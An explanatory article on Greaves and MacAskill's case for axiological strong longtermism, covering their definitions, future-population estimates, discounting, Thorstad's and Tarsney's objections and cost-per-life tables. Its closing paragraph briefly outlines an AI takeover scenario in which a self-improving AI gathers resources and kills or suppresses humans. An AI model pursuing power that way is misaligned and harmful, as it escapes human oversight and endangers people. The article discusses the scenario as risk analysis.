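# Axiological strong longtermism: Greaves and MacAskill's thesis and their argument for it

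## What does axiological strong longtermism claim, and about which decisions?

Axiological strong longtermism is a thesis in moral philosophy about what makes some choices better than others. It holds that in the most important decisions people face today, the best options are the ones that do the most good for the far future, and that most of the good these options do occurs then. The far future means everything from roughly a century from now onwards. The thesis comes from Hilary Greaves, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, and William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and time can do the most good.

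Greaves and MacAskill first set out the thesis in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, a working paper published in September 2019 by the Global Priorities Institute, the Oxford research centre that Greaves then directed. They changed the definition in a June 2021 revision (Greaves and MacAskill 2021). The other main revisions were more empirical detail on existential risk and new sections on two objections, that we are clueless about the distant future and that the argument relies on tiny probabilities (Global Priorities Institute 2021). The version of record is a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), an open-access volume edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad and published by Oxford University Press.

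Greaves and MacAskill name two forerunners of the idea. Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that total utilitarians, who rank outcomes by the sum of welfare in them, should give priority to raising the chance that humanity eventually settles space. Nick Beckstead started from somewhat broader assumptions in his 2013 doctoral thesis and concluded that the general course our descendants take over millions, billions and trillions of years matters most in expectation. Greaves and MacAskill set out to show that a similar conclusion holds on many moral views besides total utilitarianism, and that it does not depend on preventing extinction or settling space.

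### The definitions of 2019 and 2021

Axiology is the part of ethics that ranks outcomes or options as better or worse. The claim that it would be better if a healthy adult gave a kidney to a stranger is axiological, and it leaves open whether the adult ought to do so. The expected value of an option is the average of its possible values, each weighted by its probability. A rescue that has a one-in-ten chance of saving 50 lives, and otherwise saves nobody, has an expected value of five lives, which is more than saving three for certain. Ex ante value is value judged by the information available when one decides. A doctor who prescribes a drug that cures 99 patients in 100 has chosen well ex ante, even if it fails to cure the patient in question.

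In 2019 Greaves and MacAskill claimed that in "a wide class of decision situations", the ex ante best option belongs to a fairly small subset of the options, those with the best ex ante effects on the very long-run future. The very long run starts at a date they called t, which is surprisingly far off, perhaps 100 or even 1000 years from now. On their view, one can often begin comparing options by ignoring everything before t, and short-run effects do little more than break ties.

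The definition of 2021 concerns "the most important decision situations facing agents today". In those situations, Greaves and MacAskill claim:

1. Any option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future.
2. Any option that is near-best overall brings much larger benefits in the far future than in the near future.

The near future runs from the moment of decision to a time t, which Greaves and MacAskill suggest setting 100 years later, and the far future is everything after t. The near future therefore covers the rest of the lives of most people now living, and is far longer than the five or ten years that pundits mean by "the long term".

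A benefit is an increase in value over a status quo option. Since the main examples are about spending money or time, the status quo is the case in which the money or time simply goes to waste. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that another baseline would change much. "Near-best" is a matter of proportion, on a scale from zero benefit to the greatest benefit available, and "much larger" is a matter of multiples. They leave the exact cut-offs open but work through one case in an appendix. Let an option count as near-best overall if it delivers at least 90% of the available benefit. It then delivers at least 80% of the best available far-future benefit, once options that do net harm in the near future are off the table, and at least eight times as much benefit after t as before. (These figures assume that the best harmless far-future benefit is ten times the best near-future one, a premise they call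 the benefit ratio.)

The rewording fixes two problems. The size of a "fairly small subset" depends on how finely one divides the options, and using a proportion avoids this. The old definition also applied only to the single best option, so it allowed a second-best option, chosen purely for its near-term effects, to be 99% as good. In that case, ignoring the far future would sacrifice almost no value. The new first clause rules this out by covering every near-best option, unless the second-best option is also near-best for the far future.

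The second clause deals with a different gap. Suppose a charity can run any one of ten programmes. The best one does 100 units of good this century and another 100 afterwards, while the other nine do far less in both periods. This case satisfies the 2019 definition and the first clause of the 2021 definition, even though one could find the best programme by looking at this century alone and the far future is not more important in any interesting sense. The case rightly fails the second clause, because the far-future benefit is no larger than the near-future one.

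Evidence for the 2025 wording comes from a paper in the same volume, Greaves and Tarsney's *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (2023). It quotes the headline claim from the chapter as it then stood: "impact on the far future is the most important feature of our actions today". This matches the 2021 text word for word. The corresponding line in the 2019 text has "our actions" without "today".

### What the thesis leaves open

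The thesis is comparative. Greaves and MacAskill think the benefits available in the far future are many times larger than those available in the near future, which they do not regard as small. They allow that an option can do a great deal of good without being near-best for the far future. They also allow that handing out bednets against malaria, their standard example of a good near-term use of money, might turn out to be the best thing for the far future as well, though they think this unlikely.

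Because the claim is ex ante, a project can be the best choice on the evidence and still achieve nothing, or backfire. The definition does not require that expected value be the right measure of ex ante value, although Greaves and MacAskill's main argument uses it. Whether anyone can make ex ante evaluations across thousands of years is contested.

Axiological strong longtermism does not by itself imply that anyone has an obligation. That takes a second thesis, deontic strong longtermism, which says that in the most important decisions, one *ought* to choose an option that is near-best for the far future and that does much more good there than in the near future. Greaves and MacAskill argue for it with what they call the stakes-sensitivity argument. Its first premise is that one ought to choose a near-best option when a great deal of value is at stake, no serious moral prohibition applies,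 and the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor. They say the most important decisions today meet these conditions. The first premise is false on any moral theory that lets people favour their own projects whatever the stakes.

### From Shivani to society, Adam and Sophie

The main example in Greaves and MacAskill's 2019 paper is Shivani, who has $10,000 to spend on any cause and wants to improve the world as much as possible. They add that an official in charge of a public fund would serve equally well as an example, provided the fund exists to do the most good rather than for a specific purpose such as running the health or transport system.

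The main example in the 2021 version is a whole society deciding how to spend its resources, again on any cause. Greaves and MacAskill then scale the argument down to Shivani. Suppose that spending $1 billion reduces the chance of an asteroid collision this century by 1 in 120,000. Shivani's $10,000 is a hundred-thousandth of that sum, so it reduces the chance by 1 in 12 billion. The good her money can do for people alive now shrinks in the same proportion, so the comparison between far-future and near-term benefits stays the same. Greaves and MacAskill call this reasoning naive but approximately correct. They argue that small donors can fund such projects, since many of the relevant organisations accept gifts of any size. They also doubt that small sums achieve disproportionately little, because sensible funders pay for the most cost-effective work first, which makes returns more likely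 to diminish than increase. They are less sure how to answer someone who thinks one chance in billions is too small to act on. This difficulty gives some support to Schmidt and Barrett (2023), who suggest in *Longtermist Political Philosophy* that the standard case may be more robust for institutions than for individuals.

Adam is a graduate choosing between training as a development economist and training as an AI safety researcher. Greaves and MacAskill argue that whatever makes it better for Shivani to fund AI safety than to fund work against poverty also makes it better for Adam to go into AI safety. In 2019 they qualified this claim with "might", but they had dropped the word by 2021. The parallel is looser than the one between Shivani and society, because a dollar is worth the same to any laboratory, whereas Adam may be a gifted economist and a mediocre AI researcher.

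The example of Sophie, which appears only in the 2019 version, is meant to show that the thesis can hold even when the cause is fixed. Sophie has to choose between two deworming programmes in different countries. In the first country, her money would reach more children. In the second, the economy grows faster, so the gains in the children's later income, and in the next generation's income, compound more. Counting these longer-term benefits could reverse the ranking suggested by the short-term benefits. Greaves and MacAskill concede that the example plays out over decades, but expect similar points to hold over millennia. Whether they do is the point in question. With t set at 100 years, nearly everything in Sophie's case happens in the near future, so the case leaves open whether effects in the far future can change a decision.

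Greaves and MacAskill seem to have narrowed the thesis between 2019 and 2021. A commentator who compared the two definitions in a forum post, *the case for strong longtermism june 2021 update*, disagreed. On this reading, "wide" was too vague, as Greaves had admitted in an interview, and "most important" is a better label for the same decisions. That fits the examples of Shivani and Adam, but not that of Sophie, which the 2021 version drops. In 2019 Greaves and MacAskill also thought the thesis "likely" to hold in a fairly wide variety of other contexts. By 2021 they called it "possible, but far from obvious" that far-future effects come first in a much wider class of decisions, such as whether to have a child or how to set policy within a single cause area. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, a version for general readers, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley still defend the claim for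 "many situations".

### Are these the most important decisions?

The thesis follows from the cases only if a society's spending, a donor's gift and a young person's career are the most important decisions anyone faces today. If they are, the thesis follows even if what it claims about them is false of every other decision. Greaves and MacAskill support this premise in two ways. Early in the text they appeal to how much these decisions matter for the well-being of both present and future beings. In the conclusion they say that we can expect to influence the far future significantly through these decisions, and that they are among the most important "precisely because of this".

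The thesis still needs an empirical argument, even though the remark in the conclusion makes it sound circular. If a decision is important because it greatly affects the far future, then of course the far future matters greatly in the most important decisions. But suppose the effects of everything we do faded within decades. Some decisions would still matter more than others for the far future, but none would matter much, and near-future benefits would outweigh far-future ones even in the decisions that mattered most for the far future. Both clauses of the thesis could then be false. Read this way, though, the thesis no longer seems like a discovery about decisions we had already identified as important on other grounds. It claims only that the far future dominates in some decisions, including the ones under discussion.

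The earlier ground does better because it counts well-being whenever it occurs. If we rank decisions by the total value at stake, near-future stakes cannot exceed the welfare of everyone who lives in the next hundred years. Suppose the far-future stakes in a society's spending are many times larger than that limit. Then any decision that ranks higher must also owe its rank mainly to the far future. That is a large assumption, but given it, this is a decent argument for governments and very large sums. It does not cover Shivani, because her $10,000 ranks far below the routine work of a finance minister by total stakes, and Adam's career probably does too. Their choices can still count as important per dollar, or among the choices open to ordinary people, but Greaves and MacAskill do not settle on a measure.

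### How far the thesis reaches

Some longtermists apply the view well beyond philanthropy and careers. In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad reports that Beckstead extends it to decisions in global health, and that the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt extends it to the choice of topics for dinner-table conversation. Thorstad argues that the true scope is far narrower. He deliberately uses the 2019 definition, because the later one already restricts the scope, and he focuses on one way the thesis could be true, which he calls swamping. An option swamps if its expected long-term benefits are larger than the expected short-term effects of any available option. He sets aside cases like the charity with ten programmes, where the best option for the short term happens to be near-best for the long term too.

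Thorstad describes three conditions that make swamping less likely, and he thinks they are common. The first is rapid diminution, where large long-term effects may be possible but their probability falls faster than their size grows. Suppose an option's long-term effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation worth ten lives. The chance of an effect worth more than fifty lives is then below one in a million, and astronomical outcomes add practically nothing to the expected value. He does not claim that a bell curve is always the right model, and a curve that falls off more slowly could reverse the result. His argument therefore depends on his evidence that few actions have large and lasting effects, which he takes from persistence studies, a field that looks for long-lived effects of past events. The other two conditions are washing out, where the long-run effects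 are small in expectation, and option unawareness, where decision-makers do not know of the options that would do most for the far future.

Thorstad leaves open that the thesis is true of some decisions. For the sake of argument, he grants that it held when the US Congress decided in the 1990s to fund a search for dangerous asteroids, a case he considers special because it largely escapes all three conditions. He does not extend this concession to choices like Sophie's. In an abstract that the Global Priorities Institute circulated in 2021, he argued that swamping often fails within a single cause area. If he is right, the 2019 claim about a wide class of decisions is in serious doubt. The 2021 thesis could survive, but its defenders would have to show, for each decision, that the three conditions are absent or do not matter.

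Greaves and Christian Tarsney have since drawn a similar distinction between two views that often go by the same name, minimal and expansive longtermism. Minimal longtermism holds that, for the sake of the far future, it is extremely important that certain people (philanthropists, talented individuals choosing careers, and some policymakers) direct significantly more resources to reducing existential risks from technology. These are risks of extinction or of something irreversible and about as bad. Expansive longtermism also holds that there are very many ways to improve the far future greatly, that far-future effects are the main consideration in nearly all decisions by nearly everyone, and that both claims would stay true for decades even if more than half of world output went to improving the far future. Greaves and Tarsney argue that the standard argument establishes only the minimal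 view, and that the arguments for the expansive one are much more speculative.

Greaves and MacAskill limit the range of decisions because many choices don't include an option aimed at improving the far future. A transport minister planning a city's buses cannot give the budget to AI safety research, because higher authorities or the courts would step in. Someone choosing between cereal and toast cannot choose a nuclear arms treaty instead. Such choices might still affect the far future indirectly. If an employee gives half of the money left each month to a group working against engineered pandemics, every purchase changes the size of that gift. Greaves and Tarsney also describe a broader "many levers" argument: a cheaper breakfast leaves more to save, a healthier one makes for better work, both slightly affect economic growth, and growth probably makes some difference, good or bad, to the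 long-run future. If the future is big enough, even this might matter more than which breakfast tastes better.

They find the argument suggestive but inconclusive, because it depends on how much more good per dollar the best work on existential risk does than the best near-term work, and nobody knows that ratio well. If it is only ten or a hundred, the faint long-term effects of a breakfast may matter less than its flavour. If it is ten billion or more, they may matter at least as much. The same uncertainty affects how much a society should spend. Greaves and Tarsney give an example in which about 0.001% of world output now goes to reducing existential risk and returns diminish logarithmically, so that each doubling of the budget buys the same further gain. The ideal share is under 1% of world output if another dollar spent this way does ten times as much good as a dollar given to people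 in extreme poverty, and about 71% if it does 10,000 times as much. They think reasonable people could hold either ratio, in large part because estimates of how many lives would be lost in an existential catastrophe differ by tens of orders of magnitude.

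## How does the expected size of the future support the thesis?

Greaves and MacAskill compare the most good that a given sum of money could do in the next hundred years with the most it could do after that. They prove that both clauses of the thesis follow if the second amount is many times larger. They expect it to be larger mainly because so many people may live after the next hundred years.

### The benefit ratio

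Greaves and MacAskill need the benefit ratio premise, which is that the best harmless far-future benefit (F) is many times the best near-future one (N). To measure F and N, they temporarily assume that an option's value is its expected value and that value is total welfare, so near-future and far-future benefits add up.

In the earlier case, F is at least ten times N, and a near-best option has at least 90% of the greatest overall benefit. The best option overall must be worth at least F, because F is available without any near-future harm. A near-best option is therefore worth at least 0.9F. At most N of that can arrive in the near future, and N is at most 0.1F, so at least 0.8F arrives in the far future. This proves the first clause. It also proves the second, because 0.8F is at least 8N, and no option produces more than N in the near future.

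Here is an example, in arbitrary units of benefit:

| Option | Near future | Far future | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Far-future project | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Mixture | 0.5 | 9.6 | 10.1 |
| Harmful option | −95 | 100 | 5 |

If we leave out the last row for now, the mixture is the best option, so an option needs a value of at least 9.09 to be near-best. The far-future project qualifies and bednets do not. The mixture delivers 96% of the best far-future benefit and does about 19 times as much good later as it does now. The proof guarantees only 80% and eight times, because it must hold in the worst case. An option worth 1 now and 8 later would meet both limits exactly if it replaced the mixture, and it would only just count as near-best.

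Adding the harmful option, which is worth only 5 overall, leaves the same two options near-best. But it raises the greatest available far-future benefit to 100, and neither near-best option delivers more than a tenth of that. The first clause is now false, although the second clause still holds, as does the benefit ratio, which ignores harmful options. Greaves and MacAskill therefore prove the first clause only after excluding options with net expected harm in the near future. They call this restriction innocuous, which seems fair for most budgets, because an option can make the clause false only if its near-future harm is comparable in size to the best overall benefit available. Still, their statement of the thesis does not include the restriction.

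### What the far future has to beat

Greaves and MacAskill estimate near-term benefits using bednets, which save a life for about $4,000 according to the charity evaluator GiveWell, or 0.025 lives per $100. They treat this rate as a rough upper limit on the near-term good that money can do, and they assume that it holds even for very large budgets. They concede that some speculative project might do better, and they leave out work against factory farming to avoid comparing humans with other species.

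Estimates of the cost of saving a life vary a little. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) cites a 2021 GiveWell estimate of $5,000, which would lower the bar by a fifth, to 0.02 lives per $100. Finding a near-term project ten times as good as bednets would raise the bar tenfold. These changes matter little when estimates of the number of future people differ by a factor of ten billion, though a tenfold change could matter at the bottom of that range.

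### Counting future people

The number of people still to come depends on how long humanity lasts and how many people are alive at a time. Homo sapiens has survived for over 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues infer from this that we could expect at least another 87,000 years if natural hazards were the only threat. Mammal species last between half a million and six million years on average, which suggests at least a million years for us. But humans are spread across the planet and have technology that no other species has, so Greaves and MacAskill also consider the time between mass extinctions, which is 30 to 100 million years, and how long the Earth should stay habitable for humans, which is about a billion years. They acknowledge that technology also creates new ways to go extinct.

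The United Nations projects that the world's population will plateau at around 11 billion by 2100. Most estimates of how many people the Earth can sustain in the long run are above 5 billion, and Greaves and MacAskill think it at least plausible that technology could eventually support about a trillion.

The argument depends on the expected number of future people, an average weighted by probability, which can be far above the most likely number. Suppose the starting guess is 10 billion people per century for a million years. A 50% chance that nobody lives after us only halves the expected number, but a 1% chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years multiplies the original number by about a hundred.

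Space settlement and digital minds could raise the expected number of future lives much further. Civilisation in the solar system could last over 5 billion years, until the Sun leaves its main phase, and could use two billion times as much sunlight as we do now. The Milky Way has more than 250 million rocky planets at a suitable distance from their stars. Digital minds, meaning conscious artificial intelligence, would find long space journeys easier, could live in more places and might turn energy into conscious life more efficiently. Greaves and MacAskill know of no scientific obstacle to space settlement or digital minds, so they think it would be overconfident to be nearly certain that these won't happen, though they don't claim that they will.

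They take six scenarios from the researcher Toby Newberry, who multiplied how long civilisation might last by how many lives each setting could support:

| Scenario | Centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, for about as long as a mammal species | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth, with digital minds | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar system | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar system, with digital minds | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
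| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, with digital minds | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

The totals are so far apart that the largest scenario one takes at all seriously largely determines the expected number of future lives. If someone is 99.99% sure of the first row and gives the remaining 0.01% to biological humans filling the Milky Way, the Milky Way adds 10³² lives to the expected number and the first row adds 10¹⁴, so changing one's mind about the Earth barely changes the total.

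Greaves and MacAskill use three estimates of the number of future beings. Their main estimate is 10²⁴, which they consider the minimum for any reasonable estimate. A one-in-a-trillion credence in the Milky Way scenario without digital minds is enough to produce it. Their low estimate is 10¹⁸, which corresponds to a one-in-a-billion credence in the solar system scenario without digital minds and zero credence in anything bigger. Their restricted estimate is 10¹⁴, the first row of the table, which corresponds to zero credence in space settlement or digital minds. They include the smaller estimates because they understand the worry that the whole case would otherwise depend on tiny credences in speculative scenarios.

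In 2019, Greaves and MacAskill mostly used a single estimate of 10¹⁵ expected future people. They reached it by assuming a 1% chance that humanity stays on Earth for a billion years, with ten billion people per century.

### How small a reduction in risk would match bednets?

Extinction would cost all these lives, so the expected benefit of making it less likely is the cut in probability multiplied by the number of lives at stake. To match bednets, $100 has to save 0.025 lives in expectation. Dividing 0.025 by each estimate gives the cut that $100 has to buy:

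- 2.5 × 10⁻²⁶ on the main estimate
- 2.5 × 10⁻²⁰ on the low estimate
- 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ on the restricted estimate

To match bednets, $1 billion would have to lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 400 million on the restricted estimate, or by 1 in 4 trillion on the low estimate. To establish a benefit ratio of ten, it would have to do ten times better than that, which on the restricted estimate means a reduction of 1 in 40 million. Whether any project can achieve this is a separate, empirical question.

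The calculation also treats adding a future person with a good life as equal in value to saving someone alive today. Total utilitarians accept this, but many other people don't.

### Do later lives count for less?

So far a life in the year 100,000 has counted as much as a life today. Economists often give future welfare less weight just because it comes later, which is called pure time preference. Greaves and MacAskill wrote in 2019 that their argument does "not get off the ground" if one accepts pure time preference.

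Greaves and MacAskill illustrate the effect of discounting with a rate of 1% a year and a population whose size and welfare stay constant for ever. Everything from year 100 onwards then contains about 0.58 times as much discounted welfare as the first hundred years. They put the figure at "about one third", which seems to be a slip. The far future's share of *all* discounted welfare is about 37%, and 37 divided by the remaining 63 is 0.58. Either way, the infinite future after year 100 counts for less than the first century. A much larger future population would not change this much. At this rate, a life 10,000 years away has a weight of less than 10⁻⁴³, and most of the lives in Newberry's largest scenarios are much further off than that.

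Greaves and MacAskill call a zero rate "fairly uncontroversial" and say they know of no moral philosopher who would defend a positive one. Economists disagree more than this suggests. Greaves and MacAskill cite a survey of experts on discounting in which 38% agreed with a rate of zero or very nearly zero. In an earlier version of that survey, the median rate among the remaining experts was 1%.

The moral argument for a zero discount rate on well-being is still strong. Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, compares a person's date of birth to their race or sex, and argues that being born in 2960 rather than 1960 makes no difference to the value of someone's well-being. Other reasons to discount the future do not depend on *when* a person lives. We may be less able to help people who live later, or they may never exist, and the chance that they never exist can have much the same effect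 as a discount rate.

### If the risk of extinction stays high

David Thorstad builds an objection on this in *High risk, low reward*. He starts from a simple model, credited to the philosopher Toby Ord, in which each century that humanity survives is worth a fixed amount v and the risk of extinction in each century is r. If r is 20%, which is close to some longtermists' estimates for this century, the expected value of the future is only four times v. If r is 0.1%, it is nearly a thousand times v.

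If someone lowers this century's risk by a small amount d and leaves later risks unchanged, the gain is d × v/r, because v/r is the total value humanity can expect if it survives this century. If v is ten billion lives per century and r is 20%, v/r is 50 billion lives. To match bednets, $100 then has to lower the risk by 5 × 10⁻¹³, which is 2,000 times the reduction needed on the restricted estimate. At that rate, $1 billion has to lower the risk by 1 in 200,000.

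The more dangerous one thinks the world is, the less one should expect to gain by removing a given amount of danger. Most people would expect the opposite. Thorstad finds that removing all of this century's risk is worth only one extra century, because the same danger returns in the next. Even an action that cut the risk in this and every later century by a tenth would be worth only five-ninths of a century if the starting risk were 20% per century.

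He also considers the case where a century's value grows with the square of its number, so the hundredth century is worth 10,000 times as much as the first. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 4.5 present centuries when r is 20%, and almost 50,000 when r is 0.2%.

Thorstad thinks longtermists often miss this because they talk about cumulative risk, the chance of extinction at any point over a very long period. Bostrom, for instance, calculates that cutting existential risk by one-millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives, assuming humanity would then last a billion years on Earth. But to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long, humanity needs a risk of no more than about two in a million per century. That is around 100,000 times lower than the 15–20% that many longtermists estimate for this century. Reducing one danger also leaves the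 others in place, so preventing an engineered pandemic may only delay extinction.

The restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives is less cautious than it looks. At ten billion lives per century, 10¹⁴ lives take 10,000 centuries, which implies an average extinction risk of around 1 in 10,000 per century. Yet Greaves and MacAskill put the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction at 0.1% or more over the coming century, and they call that figure highly conservative. The two estimates are consistent only if the risk falls in later centuries.

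### If the danger passes

Many longtermists think that we are living through a few unusually dangerous centuries, and that if we get through them, existential risk will drop to a very low level and stay there. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan. If it is true, surviving this century matters much more than it would if the risk stayed high, because survival may lead to a long, safe future.

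The length of the dangerous period makes a great difference. The table below shows his model's results for a risk that starts at 20% per century and later falls to 0.01%, with ten billion lives per century.

| Centuries at 20% risk, including this one | Expected lives if humanity survives this century | Cut in risk per $100 that matches bednets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 × 10¹³ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 10 | 1.3 × 10¹³ | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
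| 20 | 1.5 × 10¹² | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 50 | 5.2 × 10¹⁰ | 4.8 × 10⁻¹³ |
| No end | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁻¹³ |

If the dangerous period lasts two centuries, the result is close to the restricted estimate. If it lasts fifty centuries, humanity would almost certainly not survive to reach the safe period, so that period adds almost nothing to the result.

Thorstad doubts that the period of danger will be this short. People who think the risk is high now usually blame powerful new technology, and technology will presumably become more powerful still. Their reasoning therefore seems to imply higher risk later, unless they can explain why humanity will learn to control that technology. Sagan and Ord hope that we will become wiser, but Thorstad finds this too vague, and too weak where he can quantify it. For example, a fully united humanity would care about everyone's survival instead of one nation's, but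 several nations already contain at least 5% of the world's people. For them, unity would multiply the importance of safety by at most twenty, orders of magnitude less than the hypothesis requires.

He has more respect for an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so a sensible society shifts its spending towards safety until the risk is close to zero. In Aschenbrenner's model, however, consumption causes the risk, while most people who worry about extinction blame technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a device that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. The model also assumes that society allocates its resources optimally, but in reality each country would prefer to leave the cost of global safety to the others.

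These are good reasons not to assume that the danger will pass, but weaker reasons to think it almost certainly won't. Thorstad also sets aside one important way it might pass, which is that advanced AI puts civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply posted on a forum for effective altruists, criticises the objection on this point, arguing that it works only if the chance of ever getting existential risk down to essentially zero is itself essentially zero.

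The arithmetic mostly supports the reply. Suppose we give a 1% chance to the best case in the table, two dangerous centuries followed by safety, and a 99% chance to a 20% risk per century for ever. Surviving this century is then worth about 8.5 × 10¹¹ lives in expectation, 17 times as much as under constant risk alone, and nearly all of that value comes from the 1% chance. This is still over a hundred times less than the restricted estimate, so Thorstad's objection substantially weakens the smallest version of the case. Reaching 10²⁴ again requires some chance of lasting safety combined with some chance of a very large civilisation. A constant 20% risk would in practice rule out such a civilisation, because the far side of the Milky Way is more than 50,000 light years away, so reaching it would take over 500 centuries, and the chance of surviving that long is below 10⁻⁴⁸.

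### If there are fewer people

Newberry's scenarios are based on how many lives a place could support, but people may choose to have far fewer children than that. The average number of births per woman worldwide has fallen from over 5 in 1965 to around 2.3, and many countries are well below the level needed to keep their populations steady. Demographers expect the world's population to peak by 2100 and then decline. Thorstad cites Mike Geruso and Dean Spears, who project that if the rate settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even with no risk of extinction. The restricted estimate is over 3,000 times higher.

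Groups with high birth rates might make up a growing share of the population and eventually reverse the decline. Thorstad replies that birth rates are falling quickly in those groups too, and that children often don't share their parents' views on family size. This is reasonable for the next few centuries. But the projection of 30 billion lives requires birth rates to stay low until hardly anyone is left, and demographers have no track record of forecasting over that timescale. A 1% chance that the population instead holds at ten billion lives per century for a million years would contribute 10¹² expected lives, more than thirty times that total.

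## Can money spent now change the far future enough?

Spending money to help future people is pointless if its effects die out before they are born, however many of them there will be. Greaves and MacAskill use the term "washing-out hypothesis" for the claim that the expected effects of our actions fade so fast that near-future effects matter most. In 2019 they called this the most serious objection to their thesis. They accept the hypothesis for some decisions, such as whether to click one's fingers, but not for a society's decisions about how to spend its money.

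Like the thesis, the hypothesis is ex ante. Crossing the road a minute later may change who is born centuries from now, but nobody can tell beforehand whether that will be good or bad.

### Effects that last

Greaves and MacAskill answer by looking for persistent states, which are conditions we should expect to last an extremely long time once the world enters them. Suppose the world could soon settle into either of two such states, one much better than the other, and spending money now makes the better one more likely. The benefit then lasts as long as the state does, even though the money only influences events in the near future.

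Extinction is Greaves and MacAskill's clearest example of a persistent state, because the chance of humans evolving again is minuscule. Humanity's survival has to be persistent too, which is doubtful if the risk of extinction stays high.

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney models how such effects fade. He compares spending $1 million on public health in poor countries, which he estimates would produce 10,000 years of healthy life, with spending it on a project that makes humanity slightly more likely to survive the next thousand years. The project's effect ends when something happens that would leave the world in the same state whether or not humanity had survived that long. This could be a later catastrophe that destroys humanity anyway, or the arrival of another civilisation that would have taken humanity's place if humanity had died out.

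If humanity stays on Earth, the expected value of the project is roughly p × v / r:

- p is the increase in the chance of surviving the thousand years.
- v is the value that people on Earth produce per year.
- r is the number of these cancelling events to expect per year.

Tarsney sets v at 6 billion years of healthy life, which is 600,000 times what the public health spending achieves. He deliberately sets p low, at 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He assumes that all of humanity, working on nothing else for a thousand years, could raise its chance of survival by one percentage point, and that $1 million buys two trillionths of that work. The project then beats public health only if r is below 0.000000012 a year, or one event in about 83 million years. Tarsney calls this threshold extremely demanding.

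The threshold is much easier to meet if humanity settles other stars. Tarsney assumes that settlement starts in a thousand years, spreads at a tenth of the speed of light and puts 300 million people around the average star. The number of settled stars then grows roughly with the cube of time, and r only has to be below 0.000135 a year, or about one event every 7,400 years. The project does about 0.0003 times as much good as public health if there is one event every 1,000 years, and 33,000 times as much if there is one every 100,000 years.

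Nobody knows r, so Tarsney also averages over its possible values. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity settles space and, if it does, a one-in-a-thousand chance that r is no more than one in a million per year. The project's expected value is then at least 47 times that of public health. Nearly all of that value comes from a one-in-a-million combination of assumptions, so the result will only persuade people willing to act on very small probabilities.

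The model also gives Tarsney a reason to prefer preventing extinction to reforming institutions or values. Later generations can undo a reform, or might have made it anyway, so its effects probably fade sooner.

### What $100 buys

In 2021 Greaves and MacAskill estimated how many lives, or the equivalent, $100 would save through four kinds of project. The last three columns use their main, low and restricted estimates of the number of future beings.

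| Project | Assumptions | Main | Low | Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's Spaceguard Survey, up to 2012 | Cost $71 million. An asteroid at least 10 km wide has a 1% chance of causing extinction if it hits, and warning cuts that chance by a twentieth. | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Further asteroid detection | Costs $1.2 billion. The chance of a hit in the next 100 years is 1 in 150 million. Otherwise as above. | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
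| Pandemic preparedness | Costs $250 billion. The chance of extinction in the next 100 years is 1 in 22,000, and the spending cuts it by a hundredth. | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | Costs $1 billion. The chance of catastrophe in the next 100 years is 0.1%, and the spending averts 1% of cases. | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets, for comparison | $4,000 per life | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

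Each figure is the reduction in risk from spending $100, multiplied by the number of future lives. For further asteroid detection, multiplying the chance of a hit by 1% and then by 5% gives a risk reduction of 1 in 300 billion for the full $1.2 billion. Spending $100, a twelve-millionth of that sum, therefore reduces the risk by about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹. With 10²⁴ future lives, this comes to 280,000 lives, which Greaves and MacAskill round up.

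The Spaceguard Survey did more good per dollar than bednets even on the restricted estimate, but its success left little for new funding to achieve. By 2012 it had tracked over 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least 1 km wide and had searched more than 99% of the sky for the largest ones. Another $100 spent on detection now does less than a thousandth as much good as $100 spent on the survey did. The entire remaining risk from the largest asteroids is also over a thousand times smaller than the 1 in 120,000 reduction in the Shivani example, so that example doesn't show what detecting them can achieve.

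Pandemic preparedness falls just short of bednets on the restricted estimate, but this result depends on the choice of average. Greaves and MacAskill rely on a 2017 paper by Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who used three methods and estimated the risk of extinction from a pandemic this century at between 1 in 600,000 and 1 in 50. Greaves and MacAskill set aside the method that gives the highest risk and take the geometric mean of the other two estimates, which is 1 in 22,000. The arithmetic mean would be about 1 in 1,600, and $100 would then save 0.25 lives, ten times as many as bednets would. Their choice of average is less favourable to their thesis, and their cost of $250 billion is also cautious because it pays for stronger health systems in general rather than measures against the very worst pandemics.

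As the figures stand, though, AI safety is the only one of these projects still open to funding that beats bednets on the restricted estimate, by a factor of 4,000.

### Two ways AI could settle the future

Greaves and MacAskill describe two dangers from artificial superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain. In the first, an AI at about the human level designs better and better versions of itself until it is superintelligent. Whatever its aims, it can pursue them better if it has more resources and nobody can stop it, so it takes over the world and kills or permanently suppresses humans.

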